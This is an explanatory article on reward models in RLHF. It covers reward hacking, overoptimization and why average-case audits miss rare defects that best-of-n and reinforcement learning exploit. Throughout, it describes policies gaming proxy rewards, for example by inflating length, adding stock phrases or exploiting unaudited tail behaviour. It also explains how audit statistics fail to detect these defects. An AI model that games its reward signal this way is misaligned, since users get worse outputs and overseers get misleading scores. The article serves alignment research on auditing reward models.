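# Why average-case audits of reward models can miss the errors that policy optimization finds

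## Reward models, optimization and audits

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, used in place of a person's judgment of how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores during training to decide which responses to make more likely, and after training to choose which of several responses to show the user. Both uses belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

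For mathematics and code, developers now mostly rely on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed unit test. A program can't check a short story or a counseling session this way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that reward models remain valuable for such tasks because they can encode qualities that are hard to write down. Before relying on a reward model, developers audit it, usually by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of responses. This average may not predict what happens when an optimizer searches for the responses with the highest scores.

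### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released more than 64,000 of these judgments. Their reward model was a language model with one added layer that turns its internal state into a number.

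To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that a beats b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Write each strength as e raised to a score S, divide top and bottom by the strength of a, and the formula becomes

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(a) − S(b)))) = σ(S(a) − S(b))

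where σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair with the chosen response three points ahead adds about 0.05 to the loss before averaging. With the chosen response three points behind, the pair adds about 3.05.

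Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt enter this formula. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers must check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, because its raw score is not an absolute measure. The loss is also an average over the collected comparisons, so a kind of response that never appears in them contributes nothing to the loss, and its score is an extrapolation.

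### Two ways to optimize against the score

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before any optimization.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Increasing n only adds more responses from that same policy.

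Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, by small updates that make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

maximize: expected S − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β is a constant that the developer picks. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log π(response) − log π_ref(response). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model had trained. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and only 10 at n = 60,000.

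Lambert derives the exact solution to the penalized objective. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(response) · e^(S/β). With β at 0.04, a fairly common value in practice, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by e^25, or about 72 billion. Tripling β reduces the factor to roughly 4,000. Real training runs stop well short of this solution, but the formula shows that the penalty holds back responses in proportion to their rarity under π_ref, and that a high enough score overcomes it.

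### True reward, overoptimization and reward hacking

The reward model's score, S, is a proxy reward. It should track the quality of responses, called the true reward, R. Nobody observes R directly, so experimenters approximate it with human ratings, an external benchmark or a larger reward model. Overoptimization means that further optimization raises S while R falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means raising S through errors in the score rather than better responses. A policy can do this for some time before R drops.

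Length is the standard example of a reward model error that policy optimization finds. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers to questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To measure how much of the rise in score came from length, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. The gain within buckets was only 2% of the overall gain. That figure is unreliable because the old and new answers hardly overlapped in length, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty it was still only 15%. They then trained a policy with length as the only reward. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the original policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. Those judges may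 favor length themselves, and a longer answer is sometimes more informative, so the experiment is better evidence that the higher scores came from length than that quality fell.

Developers have since worked on this error, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school mathematics problems and found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and gave lower scores to wordy correct answers.

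Baldo and colleagues trained one policy to reply as a clinical counselor and another to write stories. In both cases, the reward model's score kept climbing while an external benchmark of quality peaked and then declined, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, so an audit that judges responses one at a time would have had little reason to flag it.

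Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet that condition only if one of them is constant. Practically every reward model is therefore hackable in this strict sense, but the result leaves open how much harm a given amount of optimization does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, gave a more practical definition. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and define reward hacking as optimizing that proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In their language model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base policy earned 16.37, the policy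 optimized without any penalty earned 9.16, and the policy optimized with the best-tuned KL penalty earned 16.81.

### Average, quantile and tail

Suppose a policy writes ten responses to one prompt. The table lists them in order of score and gives each one's true reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score S | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
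| Quantile u | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward R | 20 | 28 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 5 |

The average true reward is 43. A response's quantile u is the share of responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does, so the response with a score of 2.5 has u = 0.8. Quantiles keep only the order of the scores, which suits a scale with no fixed zero. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses Q(u) for the calibration curve, which is the average true reward at each quantile over many prompts. In the table, Q(u) rises steadily and then falls sharply.

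The tail is the region near u = 1. Its tail excess is the average true reward in that region minus the average over all responses, and it depends on where the tail starts. It is +6 for the top three responses, −3.5 for the top two, and −38 for the top one. Best-of-n picks the worst of the ten responses at n = 10, but at n = 2 a random draw of two from the ten excludes that response four times in five. V_n is the expected true reward of the response that best-of-n selects.

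### Preference accuracy

Audits usually measure preference accuracy, the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%. Current work such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the original RewardBench also remains in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. It uses plain accuracy in five of its six domains. In the sixth, where questions have several right answers, it also takes the gaps between scores into account.

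The ten responses in the table above make 45 pairs. The reward model ranks the worst response first and orders the other nine correctly, so it gets nine pairs wrong and its accuracy is 36 out of 45, or 80%. A second reward model would also have 80% accuracy if it ranked the five best responses correctly, put them above the five worst, and got nine of the ten pairs among the worst five wrong. Best-of-10 returns the response worth 5 with the first model and the response worth 74 with the second.

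Pairwise accuracy counts every mistaken pair equally, whether the responses differ slightly or by the whole scale, and whether they are at the bottom of the ranking or the top. It also doesn't identify the source of the errors. The WebGPT reward model in the length experiments had an accuracy of 61.5%, but that figure doesn't show that its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

### Why an audit can miss the harm

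Preference accuracy is an average-case audit because it is a mean over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. Optimizing a policy against the reward model changes the distribution of responses. When does accuracy on the original distribution bound the harm on the new one?

The bound can fail when bad responses are present in the audited distribution but too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but outscores all the others. An audit of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of containing one of these, and if it does, that response shifts the mean by at most a thousandth of the reward's range. Best-of-n with n = 16 will return such a response on about one prompt in 600, so the audit's clean result is roughly accurate. With n = 10,000, it will return one on 63% of prompts. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a defect confined to the top fraction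 δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-n until n reaches about 1/δ.

An audit can also miss harmful responses because they lie entirely outside the audited distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator, where a policy steers a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, and an auditor who measured the correlation there would report it correctly. But the optimized policy parks cars across the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and the true reward falls sharply. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a larger sample of human driving would have helped very little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes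 the same shift in language models, where strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data.

The border between rare responses and those outside the distribution depends partly on how many samples an auditor can draw. A language model ordinarily gives any string of text some positive probability, but no feasible audit would sample a response with a probability of 10^−30. Drawing more samples, or picking samples with high scores, can expose a rare defect. The auditor has to produce responses that sampling can't reach by other means, such as running an optimizer. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own responses, so an audit on enough of them can in principle cover it, whereas reinforcement learning changes the distribution with every update. Public benchmarks are further from the reference policy to begin with, because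 their responses come from other sources. Malik and colleagues drew theirs from 20 models and some human writers, and the policy that a developer means to optimize need not be among them.

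## Statistics that measure degradation across a whole distribution

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's preferences weaken across a whole dataset when the prompts or responses are altered in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. This addresses two limits of measuring preference accuracy on a benchmark of clean prompts: accuracy ignores how much higher the preferred response scores, and clean prompts don't show how scores would change if a user mistyped a word. The paper's statistic is the most developed of this kind, and the paper also includes a training experiment that tests whether the statistic predicts harm.

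### How the test works

Reward Auditor starts from the Bradley-Terry probability σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected)), which Zang and colleagues call preference confidence. Suppose the preferred response leads by 2.2 points, for a confidence of 0.90, and a typo in the prompt cuts the lead to 1.4 points and the confidence to 0.80. Accuracy stays the same because the preferred response is still ahead, but Reward Auditor records a difference of 0.10. For every pair in the dataset, it subtracts the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it, so a positive difference is a loss. Comparing each pair with its own altered copy removes the variation caused by some pairs being harder than others.

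The null hypothesis is that the differences average zero. Two numbers measure the evidence against it:

d = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

t = d · √N

where N is the number of pairs. The first is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, which expresses the average loss in units of the variation between pairs. The t statistic also grows with the size of the sample, so with enough pairs even a tiny d produces a large t.

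Zang and colleagues use a sign-flip permutation test to judge whether t is larger than chance would produce. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, a loss of 0.10 on some pair could just as easily have been a gain of 0.10. The test therefore gives every difference a random sign, recomputes t, and repeats this B times. If c of these B values are at least as large as the observed t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 999 repetitions reaches the observed t, p is 0.001.

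They chose this sign-flipping test because the ordinary t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and nearly every reward model they examined violated that assumption under several perturbations. The sign-flipping test is exact only if the differences are symmetric around zero. A few severe losses offset by many small gains would average zero without being symmetric, but the resulting inaccuracy fades in large samples.

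A reward model fails under a perturbation if p is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, and d exceeds a tolerance m that the auditor sets in advance. Zang and colleagues call a reward model that doesn't fail "suitable". They use ten perturbations. Five alter the prompt:

- quotation marks around the question
- extra spaces around punctuation
- a random Twitter username at the end
- a random web link at the end
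- mistyped characters

The other five alter the responses:

- synonyms for key words
- a longer, more detailed version
- Markdown formatting
- translation into another language
- translation with added length and formatting

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, even for a reward model with no weaknesses. The standard remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the L p-values are no higher than αk/L, where α is the share of false alarms the auditor will accept. With ten tests and α at 0.05, a single test is flagged only if its p-value is 0.005 or less, but four can be flagged together if their p-values are all 0.02 or less. Zang and colleagues divide each threshold by the estimated probability that the perturbation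 does no damage. If that estimate is 0.5, the threshold of 0.02 rises to 0.04. They treat prompt changes and response changes as two groups, so if a reward model seems weak on style in general, the threshold is looser for each change of style.

### The audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models, most of them language models with an added scoring layer, on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. They report that 21 of the 26 failed to stay suitable on both kinds of perturbation, prompt changes and response changes, in the chat subset. The significance markers in their results give a different count. Fifteen models have a significant loss from at least one change of each kind, seven from response changes only, and four from none of the ten changes.

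By either count, changes to the responses did more damage. Translation caused a significant loss in 22 of the 26 models and synonyms in 20, compared with 11 for mistyped characters and three for extra spaces. Losses were much rarer in mathematics and code than in chat and safety. One model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, had no significant losses on code but eight out of a possible ten on safety prompts that a language model should answer.

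The audit did find weaknesses that don't show up in accuracy. Translation lowered the confidence of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B by 0.74 standard deviations, the largest effect of translation on any model in the chat subset, but didn't change the model's accuracy. Across the 26 models, the suitability results in chat correlated at most moderately with changes in accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.24 to 0.48 depending on the perturbation.

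A loss of confidence is an error only if the perturbation leaves the quality of the responses unchanged, which it doesn't always do. Zang and colleagues illustrate lengthening with a response that correctly gives Tuesday as the twenty-third day of a month that begins on a Monday. The lengthened version gives Wednesday, so a reward model should lose confidence in it.

The test is also one-sided, so it ignores gains in confidence. When Zang and colleagues added a random username to prompts that a language model should answer, FsfairX's confidence fell by 0.87 standard deviations. On prompts that the model should refuse, the same change raised FsfairX's confidence by 0.89 standard deviations. The simplest explanation is that the username moves FsfairX's scores toward refusals on both kinds of prompt. The test counts only the fall as a failure, although both results probably come from the same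 flaw.

The results also depend heavily on the dataset. Lengthening the responses caused a significant loss in four of the 26 models on RM-Bench's chat subset and in 20 of them on the chat subset of the original RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the effect reversed, from a gain of 0.38 standard deviations on RM-Bench to a loss of 0.42 on RewardBench. A larger sample might explain some of the additional significant losses, but it can't easily explain a reversal of that size. Zang and colleagues conclude that RewardBench is better at exposing weaknesses. However, results on either benchmark may not predict reward hacking, because a policy in training writes responses that come from neither.

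### The training experiment

Zang and colleagues then picked ten of the audited reward models, five with low risk in the chat subset and five with high risk. They used each reward model to train one policy on clean data and another in a perturbed environment. They trained every policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. GPT-5 judged the policies' answers on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, formatting, language and length.

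Policies trained in the perturbed environment tended to have lower win rates when their reward models were riskier, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.881. The change in a reward model's accuracy under perturbation predicted win rate much less well, with a correlation of −0.261 and a p-value of 0.47.

This is good evidence that the statistic can separate very robust reward models from very fragile ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank reward models in general, because the ten came from the two ends of the risk range. Suppose the audit separated the five robust models from the five fragile ones perfectly but ordered the models within each group at random. The correlation would still average −0.76, and it would be as strong as −0.88 in just under 10% of cases. A developer choosing between two reward models of middling risk therefore learns little from this experiment. The selection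 also biases the comparison with accuracy, because Zang and colleagues chose the ten models for their wide differences in suitability risk, not for differences in accuracy change.

The larger problem is that the outcome doesn't measure reward hacking. The experiment compares a policy trained in a perturbed setting with one trained in a clean setting, using the same reward model for both, so an error that both policies exploit equally doesn't show up in the comparison. If the reward model gave high scores to flattery, for example, both policies might learn to flatter, and neither would gain an advantage. To detect overoptimization, Zang and colleagues would have had to track both the proxy reward and the true reward during training.

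The optimization pressure was probably low, too. Each policy trained for one pass through RM-Bench's chat prompts, with 16 sampled responses per prompt. The chat subset seems to contain only 129 pairs, since the reported changes in accuracy are all multiples of 1/129. If training used only the prompts from those pairs, each policy learned from about 2,000 responses. Training on that few would usually miss an error that takes 10,000 samples to find.

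### A rare defect disappears in the mean

Zang and colleagues describe their method as an audit of the whole distribution of confidence. An early version of their paper stated the null hypothesis as the distributions being equal before and after the perturbation. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, states it as zero mean change. This is more accurate because t and d both depend on the mean difference, so they would not detect a change in the distribution's shape that left the mean unchanged.

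An audit might test two reward models on 1,000 pairs each, measuring how a perturbation changes each model's confidence in the better response. The measured changes include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the first model, the perturbation has no effect on 995 pairs but lowers confidence by 0.8 on the other five, for example from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the model switches from strongly preferring the better response to strongly preferring the worse one. For the second model, the perturbation lowers confidence by 0.03 on every pair.

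| | Rare defect | Uniform fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs affected | 5 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Loss on each affected pair | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of differences | 0.115 | 0.1 |
| Cohen's d | 0.035 | 0.3 |
| t | 1.1 | 9.5 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a t of about 1.65, so the audit flags the uniform fall but not the rare defect. But the uniform fall can leave every ranking unchanged, because the preferred response still ranks higher in any pair that started above 0.53. Best-of-n selection depends only on rankings, so in that case it would not change either.

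Making the rare defect more severe barely makes it easier to detect. Confidence can't fall by more than 1, and a fall of 1 on all five pairs would raise t only to 1.3. Each severe loss raises the mean difference, but it also raises the standard deviation, and d is the mean divided by the standard deviation. If a fraction f of the pairs has losses and the rest don't change on average, d can't exceed √(f/(1 − f)), however large the losses are. For f = 0.5% the limit is 0.07, which is below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

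More data solves part of the problem. With 10,000 pairs and the same rate of defects, t rises to 3.5, clearly significant. But the effect size stays at 0.035, so the defect would still fall within a tolerance of 0.05. A sample of only 129 pairs would miss the defect altogether about half the time.

Averaging the 1,000 differences hides the defect, but an auditor who sorted them by size would find it immediately, because losses of around 0.8 are about eight times the standard deviation of the noise.

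As a robustness check, Zang and colleagues repeated their tests with several statistics, including a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme differences before averaging. The p-values from the mean, the t statistic and the trimmed mean had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with one another. The researchers take this agreement as a sign of reliability, which it is for a shift that affects most pairs. It also suggests that the extremes have little influence on the results, because discarding the largest losses barely changed which models looked vulnerable.

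### What confidence leaves out

Some information is lost before the averaging because σ flattens out at both ends. A lead of 5 points gives a confidence of 0.993 and a lead of 50 points gives 1.000 to three decimal places, so an error that raises a response's lead from 5 points to 50 changes its confidence by only 0.007. Confidence is most sensitive to pairs that are nearly tied. It falls by 0.231 if a lead shrinks from one point to zero, but by less than 0.007 if a lead shrinks from ten points to five. The second loss is five times as large in score but lowers confidence about one thirty-fifth as much.

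This flattening, or saturation, makes sense for predicting which response a labeler will choose, since the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 100%. But reinforcement learning typically optimizes the score itself, so an extra 45 points would push a policy very strongly toward a response. The same 45 points can have almost no effect on what Reward Auditor measures. If an absurd response beats a good one by 5 points, the confidence in the good one is 0.007, so increasing the lead to 50 points can lower that confidence by at most 0.007.

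Confidence also depends only on the difference between two scores, so any error that the two responses share cancels. In the formal definition of suitability, a perturbation can alter both responses in a pair. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any response in Markdown. Putting both responses into Markdown raises both scores by two points, so the difference between them stays the same and d is zero. A policy that learns to write in Markdown still gains the two points. Reward Auditor would register the bias only if the formatting helped one response more than the other. An auditor could expose the constant bonus by reformatting only the rejected response and checking whether its score rose relative to the preferred one's.

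This limits what a clean result can show, but a failure on style is still informative. If replacing a few words with synonyms weakens a reward model's preferences, the model is partly scoring word choice, which a policy controls. The policy can't change typos in the user's prompt, so failures on changes to the response matter more for reward hacking. These failures are also broad enough to show up in a mean. With 129 pairs, an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations is significant in a single test, and many of the effects of translation and synonyms were two or three times that size.

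A policy can use such a weakness to raise its score only if the reward model favors some kind of response. A fall in confidence doesn't show this, because the reward model may have become less certain without favoring any particular style. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a method for identifying what a reward model favors, in which a language model proposes possible biases in plain words and refines them over several rounds. The method showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favors responses with hallucinated content or redundant spacing, which a policy could easily add to every answer.

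Zang and colleagues audited two 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 reward models, and neither had a significant loss from extra spaces in the chat subset. But they put the spaces in the prompt, where a policy can't add them. A fixed list of perturbations can find only the kinds of weakness its designers thought to include. An adversarial search, like the one in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), instead uses the reward model itself to guide it toward failures.

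## What best-of-n selection looks at

The statistics in the last section average over every pair in a dataset. Best-of-n returns only the top-scoring response to each prompt, so its results depend mostly on the top of the ranking. A short formula gives the exact weight of each part of the ranking, so we can work out which errors best-of-n will find at a given n and whether an average would have revealed them.

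Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues built the framework around this formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) to study when best-of-n starts to do harm. Gui and colleagues later turned the framework, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues, into an audit of reward models.

### The winner's quantile

If no two responses to a prompt have exactly the same score, the quantile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A response's quantile is the share of responses ranked below it, so a random response has a 30% chance of a quantile below 0.3 and a 90% chance of one below 0.9.

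Now draw n responses. The one with the highest score also has the highest quantile, so the winner's quantile is the largest of n independent uniform draws. It is below u only if all n draws are below u:

P(winner's quantile ≤ u) = u^n

Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n · u^(n−1). A response at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 draws all land below u, which has nothing to do with its own quality. Winners at that quantile are therefore worth Q(u) on average, like any other responses there. Multiplying each value of Q by its weight and adding up gives

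V_n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Averaging both sides over prompts gives the same formula for the average curve. At n = 1 the weight is 1 everywhere and V_1 is the plain average of the true reward. As n grows, the weight moves upward:

| n | Below the median | 50th to 90th percentile | 90th to 99th percentile | Above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
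| 4 | 6.3% | 59.4% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% |

At n = 64, the bottom 90% of responses supply about one winner in 850, and the top 1% supply almost half.

Gui and colleagues give an exact formula for a limited pool of responses, which is what auditors have. Suppose the pool has K responses to a prompt and best-of-n picks from a random n of them. The response with rank j, counting up from the lowest score, wins if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 responses below it. The probability of this is C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single graded pool therefore gives V_n for every n up to K. For the pool of ten responses in the first section, whose top scorer was worth only 5, V_n is 43 at n = 1, 48 at n = 2, 46 at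 n = 3, 42 at n = 4 and 5 at n = 10, so picking from four candidates is already slightly worse than picking at random (n = 1).

### Only the ranking matters

The formula depends only on how the scores rank the responses to each prompt. Doubling every score, cubing it or adding a constant for each prompt leaves the ranking unchanged, so V_n stays the same at every n. Best-of-n picks the top response whether it wins by 50 points or by 0.1.

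Many audit statistics lack this property. In the earlier example from Reward Auditor, a typo cut a lead from 2.2 points to 1.4 and lowered the preference confidence by 0.10. If the developer doubled every score, the same typo would lower it by only 0.05, although best-of-n would return the same responses. Recalibrating a reward model so that its predicted preferences match the observed frequencies has no effect on best-of-n either, provided the scores stay in the same order.

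An auditor can't find the danger from the scores alone. Two reward models can produce identical distributions of scores even if one gives its highest scores to the best responses and the other gives them to the worst. To estimate Q, somebody has to grade responses for true reward, including some with very high scores.

### More candidates do harm only if the curve turns down

Suppose best-of-n has picked a winner and then draws one more candidate. The new candidate replaces the winner only if it scores higher, which raises the winner's quantile. The winner's quantile therefore never falls as n grows, and if Q never falls as u rises, V_n never falls either. A noisy reward model with poor accuracy can still be safe at every n, as long as higher-ranked responses are on average at least as good as lower-ranked ones.

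Gui and colleagues also give the exact value of the extra candidate. It changes the result by the amount that Q rises or falls between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. It crosses a given level u if all n earlier draws were below u, with probability u^n, and the new draw is above it, with probability 1 − u. So

V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at u. The product u^n · (1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the eleventh candidate depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 91st percentile and the hundred-and-first on the slope around the 99th.

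A dip in Q doesn't always cause a dip in V_n. If Q rises in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.8, but with everything above the median lowered by 0.05, it falls abruptly at the median. V_n still rises with every extra candidate, because the gains on either side outweigh the drop. Gui and colleagues prove that V_n never has more turning points than Q, so best-of-n can remove a turn but can't create one. As n grows without limit, V_n approaches the value of Q at the very top. A later section covers how the distribution of a reward model's errors can make its curve turn down there.

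### How a thin defect stays hidden

Suppose two curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Best-of-n gives different results for them only when the winner lands in that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n. When it does, the true rewards differ by at most the full range of the reward. Therefore

|V_n − V′_n| ≤ (reward range) · (1 − (1 − δ)^n)

For small δ, the probability is about 1% when n is 0.01/δ, 10% when n is 0.1/δ, 63% when n is 1/δ, and almost 100% when n is 10/δ. The bound is tight because two curves that differ by the whole range throughout the slice reach it.

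Gui and colleagues conclude from this that no finite pool can rule out a later fall in V_n. For any curve and any pool size K, another curve gives nearly the same V_n for every n up to K but loses the whole benefit of selection at some larger n. With K = 256, for example, a defect in one response out of 25,600 changes V_n by at most 1% of the reward range at any n the auditor can test.

### Two reward models with nearly equal averages

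Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that Q(u) is the share of correct answers at quantile u. Two reward models both have Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u up to the 99.9th percentile. Above it, the first model's Q keeps rising toward 0.8, while the second's drops to zero.

| n | First model | Second model | Winners from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.1% |
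| 10 | 0.764 | 0.756 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.720 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.294 | 63.2% |

The averages at n = 1 differ by 0.0008. They should be equal if both models score the same policy's responses, because with a single draw there is nothing to select from. Spreading the missing 0.0008 over the rest of the second curve would remove the difference and change no other figure in the table by more than 0.001.

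Preference accuracy separates the two models only slightly better. If every prompt has these curves, the first model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 63.9% of the time, and the second 63.7%. On a benchmark of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about one percentage point.

The second model reaches its best result, 0.765, at n = 22, much earlier than 1/δ = 1,000 might suggest. On the rising part of the curve, the gain from going from n to n + 1 candidates shrinks quickly. It is about 0.4/((n+1)(n+2)), or 0.0030 for the eleventh candidate and 0.0007 for the twenty-third. The defect takes away close to 0.0008 per extra candidate throughout this range. Because both amounts are so small near the peak, a developer can pass the best n long before the damage is large enough to notice. By n = 100 the second model is 0.045 below its peak, and from about n = 290 it does worse than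 random choice.

### What the example proves

An average over responses weights every quantile equally, so the top slice of width δ can move it by at most δ times the reward range. Preference accuracy is only slightly more sensitive, since about 2δ of all random pairs include a response from the slice. Best-of-n gives the same slice a weight of 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Q can take any value in the reward's range within the slice, whatever it is elsewhere, so two reward models can have practically equal averages and opposite results under best-of-n.

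The first two premises are arithmetic. The last is a claim about what is possible, and a skeptic can accept it while doubting that it matters in practice. Because a reward model is a single learned function, the flaws that distort its scores at the top of the ranking usually affect its scores lower down as well. For example, the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length across all the responses, not only the highest-scoring ones. If most defects are broad, a reward model that scores the top responses badly will usually be mediocre on those in the middle, and ordinary accuracy will give some warning.

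Measured declines in accuracy only partly answer this question. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generate up to 512 answers to each problem. OASST, an open reward model, selected one of them, and the true reward was whether that answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder problems of MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks.

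The formula gives a minimum width for these defects. The narrowest defect that could lower accuracy this much is one where Q rises up to some quantile and every answer above it is wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, winners from below such a defect would be right at least 17.3% of the time, so an overall accuracy of 1.7% means that at least 90% of the winners at n = 512 came from the defect. Setting 1 − (1 − δ)^512 to 0.90 gives a width δ of about 0.45%. The same calculation gives about 0.06% for MATH-500 and 0.02% for GSM8K. The real defects are probably wider, because some top-scoring answers are presumably correct, especially on GSM8K. But a defect of the minimum width would have barely changed an average in any of the three cases.

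The best evidence for the skeptic comes from Gui and colleagues' own tests on real reward models. Failures among the highest-scoring responses were rare, and preference accuracy predicted them about as well as the paper's tail statistic did, so accuracy is useful for finding the reward models most likely to fail at ordinary values of n. But experiments of this size can't show that defects affecting a smaller share of responses are rare. A defect in one response out of 100,000 would change accuracy at n = 512 by at most half a percentage point, which is too little for Yu and colleagues to have detected on any of their benchmarks. The skeptic may be right about typical failures, but developers can't rely on that if they use a much larger n than anyone has tested.

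### Is a rise and then a fall inevitable?

In their abstract, Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and subsequent fall of true reward "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". The class consists of methods with one adjustable setting, such as n, that meet two conditions. First, raising the setting must make high-scoring responses more likely relative to low-scoring ones. Best-of-n meets this condition because going from n₁ to a larger n₂ multiplies the weight at score quantile u by (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the weight changes with the setting must increase with u. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + ln u, which also increases with u.

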